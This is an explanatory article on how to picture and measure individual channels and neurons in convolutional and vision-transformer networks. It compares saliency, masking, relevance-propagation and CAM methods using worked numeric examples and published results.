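# Saliency for single neurons and feature maps: what pictures of individual channels in a vision network can and cannot show

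## Channels, feature maps and the four pictures made of them

A convolutional network, the dominant design in computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, processes an image in layers. Each layer contains channels, which are learned filters that respond to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Researchers often study such a network by making a picture of one channel and giving the channel a name, such as "dog face" or "wheel". *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes channel 1660 of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. This channel responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A picture of it can show only one of the two or blend them, and either way a reader may misname the channel.

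### How a convolutional layer makes feature maps

The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, stored as 32 × 32 × 3 numbers (red, green and blue for each pixel). A filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 learned weights. At each position on the image, the convolutional layer multiplies the 75 numbers under the filter by the corresponding weights, then adds up the products and a constant. The filter moves one pixel at a time and fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so the results form a 28 × 28 grid, called a feature map or activation map. Six filters give six feature maps. The next layer takes all six as its input and uses filters of 5 × 5 × 6 weights, so every channel in that layer draws on all six maps.

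A channel is one such filter applied at every position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, when an object moves left in the image, its response moves left in the map. This is why it makes sense to speak of one channel responding to one pattern.

A researcher can display the first layer's weights directly as tiny colour images. In AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, these mostly show edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. Filters in deeper layers can't be displayed this way because their input channels, whether six or several hundred, don't correspond to red, green and blue. Researchers therefore need the indirect pictures described below.

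Two more operations, ReLU and pooling, usually follow a convolution. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy layer whose three weighted sums are about 0.67, 1.57 and −3.02; after ReLU, the layer passes on 0.67, 1.57 and 0. A sum of −0.01 would also have become 0, so the next layer receives the same value whether a sum was slightly or strongly negative. Pooling shrinks the maps. Max pooling, the most common form, divides each map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps the largest value in each, so a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. This halves the map's width and height and makes the location of a response less precise.

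The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the receptive field of a value as everything in the earlier layers that may affect its calculation. For pictures, the part that matters is the part in the image. After L layers of filters K pixels wide, this part is 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels across, so 3 × 3 filters alone would need 112 layers to cover an image 224 pixels wide. Pooling, or moving the filter two pixels at a time, makes it grow much faster. The receptive field is only an outer limit, so a pixel inside it may have negligible influence.

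Of these terms, "neuron" causes the most confusion. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses it for one channel at one position, written layer[x, y, z], and writes a whole channel as layer[:, :, z]. By this definition, a layer with 256 feature maps of 13 × 13 has 256 channels and 43,264 neurons. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about the term and that many papers call the entire channel a neuron. The difference matters when someone wants a single number to study (a "unit", in the neutral term), because a neuron in the first sense is already one number, while a channel is a grid that has to be reduced to one. Hesse and colleagues sum over all positions, which favours images where the pattern fills the frame. Taking the maximum would instead favour images with one very strong spot.

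### Channels in a vision transformer

Since about 2021, transformers have largely displaced convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer directly to images by cutting them into square patches and treating the patches as a sequence, as a language model treats words. Each patch becomes a token, a list of numbers that the network revises from layer to layer. ViT-B/16, a standard model with patches 16 pixels wide, has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers per token, called hidden dimensions. Each block has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward step expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth function similar to ReLU, and reduces them to 768 again. The network makes its final classification from one extra token, the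 class token, which does not correspond to any patch.

These blocks have no sliding filters, but they still produce something close to a feature map. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) take the same entry from every patch's list and arrange the values in a grid that matches the patches' positions in the image. For one entry in the fifth layer, the image that activated it most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the map was bright over the gravel and dark over the lizard. Attention gives every token a receptive field covering the whole image from the first layer on, so the gravel could have affected the values anywhere in the map. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the maps nonetheless stay local until the last layer, where they become nearly uniform. A last-layer entry that responds to shopping carts does so across the whole grid, so its map can't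 be used to locate the cart.

In a vision transformer, the natural translation is to call one entry across all patches a channel and that entry at one patch a neuron, but usage varies. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, call the hidden dimensions "feature channels". *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) uses "neuron" for a single entry of a single patch. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, reserve "neuron" for the output of the first half of the feed-forward step, where each patch's list of entries is longest.

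When Ghiasi and colleagues synthesised images for entries of the long feed-forward list, they got recognisable textures and objects, but for the shorter lists inside the attention step they got mostly high-frequency noise. They suspect that too much information is packed into the shorter lists' 768 entries. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a function like ReLU makes individual entries meaningful because it acts on each one separately, while in parts of a transformer without such a function the meaningful directions may run across many entries. This could also explain the result. The feed-forward list is both longer and subject to such a function, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

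### The four pictures

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduces a program that shows all the common pictures of a channel on one screen, next to a live webcam image. The program runs a close copy of AlexNet, and the paper's examples come from the fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 maps of 13 × 13.

The simplest picture is the **feature map**, drawn as a small greyscale image, which shows where in the input image the channel responds and how strongly. For example, channel 151 responded to the faces of people, a cat and lions, even as the scale, pose and lighting changed, although the network's training classes include no "face". The map is coarse. When it is stretched over an input 227 pixels wide, each cell is about 17 pixels across, but the cell's value depends on a considerably wider receptive field. The pixels responsible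 for a bright cell may therefore lie partly outside the area it covers.

Those pixels can be found with a **saliency map**, a heatmap over the input that shows which pixels a chosen number inside the network depends on. The method was first used for class scores, and *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes two basic ways to make one. A researcher can slide a small grey square over the image and record how much the number drops at each position, or can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the number would change if each pixel changed slightly. Replacing the class score with a channel's activation gives a saliency map for that channel. The two methods can disagree because the square hides a whole region, while the gradient measures the effect of very small changes. Barez and colleagues describe such methods as showing which inputs matter but not how the network processes them.

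Both pictures concern one image at a time, whereas **top-activating images** are drawn from a whole dataset. A researcher runs the dataset through the network, ranks the images by the channel's response, and displays the top few, often nine and often cropped to the relevant patch. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, notes that the dataset may lack the most informative images, and that the top nine may all represent just one of several things the channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues ran into the second problem with channel 2 of the same layer. Its top nine images all show dogs, but on a webcam scene the channel's feature map was also active over the flowers on a blanket.

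**Feature visualisation** dispenses with the dataset. Starting from random noise, the researcher adjusts the pixels step by step so as to raise the channel's activation, in search of the image that would excite it most of all. If *x* is the image, *a* the activation and η a step size, each step is

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

and Zhu and Cangelosi repeat it a thousand times. The term ∂a/∂x is the same gradient that a saliency map displays. A saliency map shows it once, at a real photograph, while feature visualisation follows it away from any photograph to wherever it leads. Olah and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. If a channel's top images all show dogs on lawns, for instance, they cannot settle whether it responds to the dog or to the grass, and an image built from nothing might. But the procedure finds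 only a local peak, and the plain version of it produces noise that excites the channel and means nothing to a person. Every presentable image of this kind therefore owes something to added constraints, such as blurring or jittering the image between steps, as well as to the channel.

### What drives a channel and what the channel does

All four pictures concern only the part of the network between the image and the channel, so they are evidence about what makes the channel respond. How that response affects the network's output is a separate question. People often confuse the two, for example when they see that a channel responds to wheels and say that the network "uses" it to recognise cars.

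A channel can respond strongly to part of an image without affecting the network's classification. The later layers may give the channel very little weight, or other channels may carry the same information, so that switching this one off changes nothing. Bau remarks of figures that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014 that the responses of individual neurons seemed uncorrelated with the image regions on which the classification depended. Wang and colleagues regard visualisation as too dependent on subjective judgement. They instead score neurons by how the predicted probability changes as they scale the neurons' values up from zero to their actual level.

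The most direct way to learn about a channel's effects is to remove it, usually by setting it to zero, which researchers call ablation. Feucht and Bau recount an experiment on a network that classifies scenes. The researchers found a channel (they call it a unit) whose strong responses coincided with snow, and when they set it to zero, accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10 per cent. The drop in accuracy is evidence of the channel's effect on the output, but learning what makes the channel respond takes separate evidence, such as the overlap with snow. The ablation does not show, for example, whether the same channel also responds to white tablecloths.

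### Blank, object-specific, polysemantic

People who look at pictures of a channel tend to judge it blank, monosemantic or polysemantic. A blank channel has an empty map or heatmap and appears to do nothing. A monosemantic, or object-specific, channel responds to one kind of object, such as dogs, and to little else. A polysemantic channel responds strongly to several unrelated things, as channel 1660 does.

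A single picture is not enough to support any of these verdicts. An empty feature map shows that the channel was zero on one image, whereas a dead channel is zero on every image in a dataset. "Object-specific" is often too narrow a reading. Olah and colleagues show a channel whose synthesised image suggests the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimised for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The real photographs that excited the channel included one of a spoon with roughly the right colour and texture.

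Whether a channel is "polysemantic" depends on which things someone judges to be unrelated. Another channel in the same study responds to many kinds of ball, which look quite different but still fit one idea. A third responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, which are hard to group under one idea. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two concepts and changing its activation alters the network's behaviour with respect to both. By that definition, none of the four pictures can establish that a channel is polysemantic, because none of them involves the network's output.

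## Tracing one channel's response back to the image

A feature map shows where on its own grid a channel responds. To trace that response back to the pixels, researchers adapted a method for explaining class scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but near one particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score S with respect to the pixels:

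w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x = x₀

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. Each pixel of a colour image has three derivatives, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three at each pixel and called the result a class saliency map. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would raise or lower the score a lot.

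The same derivation works for an activation in any layer, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, although they applied it only to classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, wrote down the general version. If A(x) is the full block of values that a network, or the first part of one, produces for image x, then

saliency = ∂⟨p, A(x)⟩/∂x

where p is a block of fixed weights of the same shape, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". If p is 1 at one entry and 0 everywhere else, the formula gives the saliency map of a single neuron. If p is 1 across a whole channel, it gives a map for the sum of that channel's feature map.

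### Which number stands for the channel

Write A_k(u, v) for the value of channel k at row u and column v. The three kinds of saliency are then:

- for a neuron, ∂A_k(u, v)/∂x;
- for a feature map, ∂F(A_k)/∂x, where F is some rule that reduces the grid to one number;
- for a layer, ∂F(A₁, …, A_K)/∂x, where F reduces all K maps together to one number.

A neuron's activation is already a single number, but a feature map or a layer has to be reduced to one before its gradient can be computed. The usual choices are the maximum, the sum and the squared norm (the sum of the squared values). The gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the strongest neuron. The gradient of the sum weights all positions equally. The gradient of the squared norm is 2 Σ A_k(u, v) · ∂A_k(u, v)/∂x, which weights each position in proportion to its activation. A saliency map for a whole layer made in any of these ways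 mixes the layer's channels, so a reader can't tell which of them depends on a given region.

The choice of F can determine whether a pixel appears in the heatmap. For example, a channel with the filter (1, −1) and a ReLU responds where a pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. For an image of four pixels in a row, with brightness (4, 1, 0, 3), the weighted sums are 4 − 1 = 3, 1 − 0 = 1 and 0 − 3 = −3. ReLU turns the last one into 0, so the feature map is (3, 1, 0).

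| Number chosen | Its value | Gradient for pixels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Second position only | 1 | (0, 1, −1, 0) |
| Maximum | 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Sum | 4 | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| Squared norm | 10 | (6, −4, −2, 0) |

Pixel 2 affects both active positions. Brightening it lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount, so the effects cancel in the sum and the pixel disappears from the map. The maximum uses only the first position, so pixel 2 stays in the map but pixel 3 drops out. The squared norm weights the first position three times as heavily as the second, so the effects no longer cancel and pixels 1, 2 and 3 all appear. This weighting also makes weak responses fainter relative to strong ones. Pixel 4's saliency is zero in every row because ReLU zeroes the only position that depends on it.

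Dropping the signs also loses information. The map for the maximum becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), which no longer shows that the response rises with pixel 1 and falls with pixel 2. That difference is most of what there is to know about a channel that detects edges or contrasts.

Software can set F by default without the user noticing. In Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, giving a complete index returns the saliency of one neuron, and selecting a range of positions returns the saliency of their sum, according to the library's *Neuron Attribution* page. Selecting a whole channel as a range therefore produces the "sum" row of the table, including its cancellations. To use the maximum or the squared norm instead, the user has to supply a small function that computes it.

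Captum's terms are also easy to misread. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* uses "neuron attribution" for the contribution of each input feature to a hidden neuron, which is the subject here, and "layer attribution" for the contribution of each neuron in a layer to the network's output. To attribute a whole layer's response to pixels, one uses a neuron method with a function that combines the layer's values.

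### Methods that remove or replace pixels

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a pixel, so it doesn't tell us how much of the present activation the pixel accounts for. To measure that, we have to specify the value the pixel would otherwise have, which is called the baseline. The table below applies the common methods to the sum of the feature map in the four-pixel example, with 0 as black and 2 as grey.

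| Method | Baseline | Result for pixels 1 to 4 | Typical cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | (1, 0, −1, 0) | one backward pass for each unit |
| Gradient times input | black, implicitly | (4, 0, 0, 0) | one backward pass for each unit |
| Integrated gradients | black | (4, 0, 0, 0) | about 50 backward passes for each unit |
| Integrated gradients | grey | (2, 0, 2, 0) | about 50 backward passes for each unit |
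| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | black | (3, 0, 0, 0) | hundreds or thousands of forward passes |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | grey | (2, 0, 1, 0) | hundreds or thousands of forward passes |
| Random masking | black | (4, 2.5, 2.25, 2.25) | thousands of forward passes |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | black, implicitly | (4, 0, 0, 0) | one modified backward pass for each unit |

**Gradient times input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model, this product is what the pixel contributes to the total, and in the example the four products add up to the map's sum of 4. But pixel 3 gets a score of 0 because its value is 0, even though the second position is active only because pixel 3 is darker than pixel 2. The method in effect compares the image with a black one, so it can never assign importance to a black pixel.

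**Integrated gradients** makes the comparison explicit. It moves in a straight line from a baseline image x⁰ to the real image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled. For a unit with activation a, pixel i receives

(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂a/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)

As Bau explains, these values add up to the difference between the channel's activations on the image and on the baseline. How the method divides this total among the pixels depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, pixel 1 accounts for the full total of 4, while with a grey one, pixels 1 and 3 account for 2 each.

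For the maximum, even the sign can change with the baseline. Pixel 2 gets −1 against black and +1 against grey. Both values are correct, because the pixel is brighter than black, which weakens the response, and darker than grey, which strengthens it. Captum uses a baseline of zero and 50 steps by default. Many networks receive images from which the average colour has already been subtracted, so zero is a mid-tone for them rather than black.

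**Occlusion** covers part of the image and measures the drop in activation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the summed activity of the fifth-layer map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. In a picture of a dog, the map's activity fell when the square covered the face. In a picture of a car, the strongest map depended on some text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. Both measurements used the same photograph and square, so the two heatmaps differ only because of the quantity recorded.

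Here the baseline is whatever fills the covered region. A flat grey square has edges, and a channel may respond to them. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues found that the colour of the square affects which regions look important (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016). Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used small patches of random pixels instead (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, 2014). They placed 11 × 11 pixel patches at positions three pixels apart, producing about 5,000 altered copies of each image.

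Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, went further and filled each hole with plausible content. For every patch, they drew 20 samples from a statistical model of what usually appears next to the surrounding pixels, then took the difference between the unit's real activation and its average over the samples. With this method, a patch that is easy to predict from its surroundings, such as plain blue sky, scores low even if the channel responds to sky. The method was also slow, taking half an hour per image with AlexNet and five hours with VGG, a deeper network, on the hardware of the time.

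**Random masking** hides many parts of the image at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, devised it for class probabilities in networks whose insides are inaccessible. The program generates coarse grids of ones and zeros at random, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, and multiplies the image by each one. The saliency map is the average of the masks, each weighted by the network's output for the masked image. *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021) gives the version that also divides by the average mask value. With a unit's activation a in place of the probability, it reads

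saliency = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σ a(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ

where N is the number of masks, E[M] is the average mask value and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The value for each pixel is then the unit's average activation over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

In the four-pixel example, only this method gives pixel 2 a distinctive value for the sum. With pixel 1 hidden, the sum is 1 if pixel 2 is visible and 0 if it is hidden too. Occluding one pixel at a time misses this effect because it never hides both. But pixels 3 and 4 score 2.25, the average response over all sixteen possible masks, although neither changes the response under any mask. A reader therefore has to treat 2.25 as the zero point. A colour scale running from black at zero to the maximum score would make these two pixels look moderately important.

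When masks are weighted by a channel's activation instead of a class probability, a few masks that excite the channel strongly can dominate the average, because activations have no upper limit. The grid also limits detail. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid, a common size. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 28 pixels wide, which is too coarse for a channel in an early layer, whose whole receptive field may be smaller than one cell. The method also has a baseline, even though nobody chooses one. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that multiplying the prepared image by a mask amounts to replacing the hidden parts with one constant colour.

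Random masking can take less computation than a gradient method for someone studying a whole layer, even though it needs thousands of forward passes and a gradient for one channel needs only one backward pass. Each forward pass computes the activations of every channel, so the same masked images can be used for all of them, while a gradient method needs a new backward pass for each channel. For a single image, covering the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 would take over 100,000 backward passes with integrated gradients at 50 steps, compared with 4,000 forward passes with random masking.

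**Relevance propagation** starts from the unit's activation and passes it down layer by layer. Grün and colleagues describe the original version (Bach and colleagues, 2015) as a flow of relevance from the final layer to the pixels. To apply it to an internal unit, we start at that unit and set every other value in its layer to zero. Under the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed to its weighted sum. In the example, the first position has the value 4 − 1 = 3, so pixel 1 receives 4 and pixel 2 receives −1.

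This is the same as gradient times input. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier proofs that the simplest version of the rule reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Practitioners therefore tend to use other rules in some layers, which give different maps. These maps are still quick to compute. On a laptop graphics card, one such propagation took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad, which averaged the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image.

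For single neurons, Captum offers integrated gradients, gradient averaging and ablation of image regions, as well as DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which change how the backward pass handles ReLU. Its list of neuron methods doesn't include random masking or relevance propagation, so users have to build those themselves.

### Stretching the feature map over the image

Many published heatmaps of channels are feature maps enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid on top of it, without any of these methods. This takes no extra pass through the network, and Captum's *Base Classes* page documents a function for it. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method for class scores, uses the same step.

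The overlay looks more precise than it is. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out that the final maps of ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 values, so any smooth shading in the overlay probably comes from the enlargement. A more serious problem is that each cell's value also depends on pixels outside the area it covers, and the pixels in its receptive field influence it very unequally.

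Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out how unequally the pixels in a receptive field influence a value. If every filter is two pixels wide with both weights equal to 1, a pixel's influence on a value several layers up is the number of paths that connect them. After two layers the influences are 1, 2, 1, and after four they are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. These are the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as the number of layers grows. The influences also approximately follow a bell curve with random weights and in networks with ReLU.

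For n layers of filters k pixels wide with equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

so the region with real influence grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical receptive field grows with the depth itself. With 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels across. The standard deviation is about 3.7 pixels, and two of these on either side of the centre span only about 15 pixels.

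Luo and colleagues also measured a trained network, since trained weights differ from the idealised ones. The network labelled street scenes, and its top layer had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide. The region with noticeable influence was much smaller, about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after it. The stretched map still understates this region, because each cell of the layer stands for only 16 pixels, about a ninth of the region's width after training.

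Zhou and colleagues got a similar picture using occlusion. For each channel, they took the images that activated it most, measured how covering each patch changed its response, centred the results on the strongest position, and averaged them. The following figures, in pixels, are for their scene-classifying network, which has the same design as AlexNet. The cell widths follow from the size of each layer's grid.

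| Layer | Width of one stretched cell | Measured field | Theoretical field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | about 8 | 18 | 19 |
| Second pooling | about 17 | 37 | 67 |
| Third convolution | about 17 | 52 | 99 |
| Fourth convolution | about 17 | 60 | 131 |
| Last pooling | about 38 | 72 | 195 |

At every depth, the measured field is roughly two to three and a half times as wide as the cell. The measured widths are also averages, with a spread of 20 pixels in the last row. In a single photograph, the pixels that matter may be far from the centre, and the stretched map cannot show this.

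The best measurements of the resulting error come from prototype networks, classifiers that explain a decision by matching a patch of the image to a similar patch from the training set. The network stores a list of values for each training patch (the prototype) and compares it with the values at every position of its last feature maps. This produces a similarity map, which two well-known designs, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, stretch over the image to show the patch. A similarity score combines all the channels at a position, but it has the same receptive field as each of them, so the error has the same geometry for a single channel, though the exact error rates may differ.

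Xu-Darme and colleagues tested both designs on photographs of 200 bird species with known bird outlines. They compared the stretched map with SmoothGrad (multiplied by the input) and a form of relevance propagation, starting the latter two from the position with the highest similarity. For each method they took the top 2 per cent of pixels and counted a miss when fewer than 5 per cent of these lay on the bird. For the patches that ProtoTree picked out in test images, the stretched map missed the bird 51.9 per cent of the time, SmoothGrad 14.5 per cent and relevance propagation 0.5 per cent. Someone looking at the stretched maps would have concluded that the network often based its comparisons on branches and other background, a bias that was mostly absent.

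Highlighting the bird is weak evidence by itself, because a method that always highlighted the main object would pass too. Xu-Darme and colleagues also deleted the highlighted pixels, up to 2 per cent of the image, and measured how far the similarity fell. On their scale, 200 means that deletion made no difference, and lower is better. For the same ProtoTree patches, the stretched map scored 190, SmoothGrad 164 and relevance propagation 130. So the pixels highlighted by the stretched map had little effect on the similarity, and even the best method found only part of what mattered within 2 per cent of the image. For ProtoTree's stored prototypes, about 7 per cent of the image had to be deleted using relevance propagation before the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value.

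The error is much smaller when the object fills the frame. ProtoPNet used photographs cropped to the bird, and with a ResNet-50 backbone, the stretched map missed the bird 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for relevance propagation. A stretched map may therefore look right on tightly cropped photographs because of the cropping.

Training can reduce the mismatch. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) added a term to ProtoPNet's training that rewards spatial alignment, and the similarity maps then changed less when the image was modified. Someone studying an existing network can instead find the strongest cell of the map and trace it back through the layers, which takes a single backward pass for one channel and one image. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) did this with relevance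 propagation.

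## Measuring how much a channel contributes to the output

A saliency map traces a channel's response down to the pixels. To measure how that response affects the classification, we trace it up to a class score, usually the logit, which is the score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Ablation tests a channel's effect directly but needs a forward pass for every channel. Most of the methods below use gradients to estimate the effects of all the channels in a layer at once.

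### Activation times gradient

The simplest estimate of a channel's contribution multiplies each value A_k(u, v) in its feature map by the gradient of the class score S with respect to that value, and adds up the products over all positions:

C_k = Σ A_k(u, v) · ∂S/∂A_k(u, v), summed over positions (u, v)

If the positions of the feature map (3, 1, 0) from the four-pixel example enter the score with weights 3, −1 and 0, the score is 9 − 1 + 0 = 8. The gradients are the weights, so the positions contribute 9, −1 and 0, and the channel contributes 8 in total. This estimate is exact because the score is a weighted sum of the activations. With further ReLU layers between the channel and the score, it is only a linear approximation.

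Hesse and colleagues used this measure to decide which classes a channel matters to. For every training image of a class, they divided the channel's contribution by the total for its layer. They counted the channel as relevant to the class if its share passed a threshold in a large enough fraction of the images. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 counted as relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower".

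### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM also combines activations with gradients, but it averages the gradients first. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each channel the weight

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂A_k(u, v), summed over the Z positions

and then build a heatmap from the weighted feature maps:

L(u, v) = ReLU( Σ α_k · A_k(u, v) ), summed over channels k

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the map sometimes highlighted more than that class.

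In the example, the weights 3, −1 and 0 average to 2/3, so Grad-CAM shows (2, 0.67, 0) for this channel. Position 2 looks like weak support for the class, although it lowers the score by 1. Grad-CAM can't avoid this because averaging leaves each channel with a single weight, which can scale the whole feature map or flip its sign but can't adjust positions separately.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging:

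H(u, v) = Σ A_k(u, v) · ∂S/∂A_k(u, v), summed over channels k

For the example channel this gives (9, −1, 0). These are the same products that appear in C_k. Summing them over positions gives a score for each channel, and summing them over channels gives a score for each position.

Whether Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give different heatmaps depends on how the network ends. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps to one number and multiplies that number by one weight per class. Every position of a channel therefore has the same gradient, and Draelos and Carin show that the two methods then give the same map, up to a constant factor, at the last convolutional layer. Weights that differ between positions, such as (3, −1, 0), can't occur there, but they can occur in earlier layers and in networks that feed their last feature maps into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for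 every position. With just one such layer, the values in the HiResCAM map add up to the class score, apart from a constant. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as AlexNet, neither method has a guarantee.

To see how large the error gets, Draelos and Carin modified two standard networks to end in a single fully connected layer without averaging. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, they measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the positions. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and network. For HiResCAM it was zero, which is not separate evidence because it follows from the proof.

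People tend to prefer Grad-CAM's heatmaps to HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's are less accurate. When Draelos and Carin showed online workers pairs of heatmaps, one from each method, the workers judged Grad-CAM's more focused on the named object for most classes. For sofas, they favoured Grad-CAM in 80 per cent of judgements and HiResCAM in 13 per cent. A heatmap may cover an object well because averaging has spread it out. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a finding in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

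Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against occlusion on 2,510 photographs. Its heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, which was higher than guided backpropagation's 0.168 but still low on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

### Averaging over many images

All these measures take the gradient at a single image, which fails when the score has saturated. Suppose the score in the example is capped at 2, and the channel would otherwise push it much higher. A small change in any activation then has no effect on the score, so every gradient is zero. Activation times gradient gives the channel a contribution of 0, even though removing the channel would lower the score from 2 to 0.

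Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the gradient over a whole distribution P of images. The internal influence of a neuron is

I_k(u, v) = ∫ ∂S/∂A_k(u, v) · P(x) dx

where the integral runs over images x. P may contain a single image, in which case the influence is just the gradient, or all photographs of cats, or the images on a straight line between a baseline and a photograph. S doesn't have to be the score of one class either. Leino and colleagues took the difference between the scores for "sports car" and "convertible" and looked for the most influential feature map in a middle layer of VGG16. In most of their photographs, the part of the image behind its response was the car's roof.

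Internal influence leaves out the activation, so it measures how sensitive the score is to a neuron and ignores how active the neuron was. Neuron conductance includes both. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived it from integrated gradients, by keeping only the part of each pixel's attribution that passes through the neuron. With baseline image x⁰, the conductance of a neuron is

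Σ (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂A_k(u, v) · ∂A_k(u, v)/∂xᵢ dα, summed over pixels i

with the derivatives taken at x⁰ + α(x − x⁰). For a channel, one adds up the conductances of its neurons. Over a whole layer, they sum to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. By the chain rule, the conductance equals

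∫₀¹ ∂S/∂A_k(u, v) · dA_k(u, v)/dα dα

The calculation goes from the baseline to the image in small steps and, at each step, multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point. This needs only ordinary gradient code, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues had to write special operators and limited one of their experiments to 100 images because of the computation required.

The table applies the measures to the example channel, with a black image as the baseline and the other channels left out. In the last column, the score rises normally up to 2 and then stays there.

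| Measure for the channel | Sums or averages over | Unlimited score (8) | Score limited to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | positions | 4 | 4 |
| Activation times gradient | positions | 8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM weight | positions | 0.67 | 0 |
| Internal influence | images on the line, then positions | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | steps on the line, then positions | 8 | 2 |
| Drop in score when the channel is set to zero | nothing | 8 | 2 |

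Conductance matches the drop in both columns, but partly because the example has only one channel. In a real layer, the effect of removing one channel depends on the other channels' activations.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each of 100 photographs, they removed the ten highest-scoring channels one at a time and correlated the scores with the resulting drops in the logit. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, the simplest gradient measure, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They consider the test biased in favour of activation times gradient, since removing one channel at a time resembles taking a gradient. But the test is appropriate for someone who wants to know what removing a single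 channel would do.

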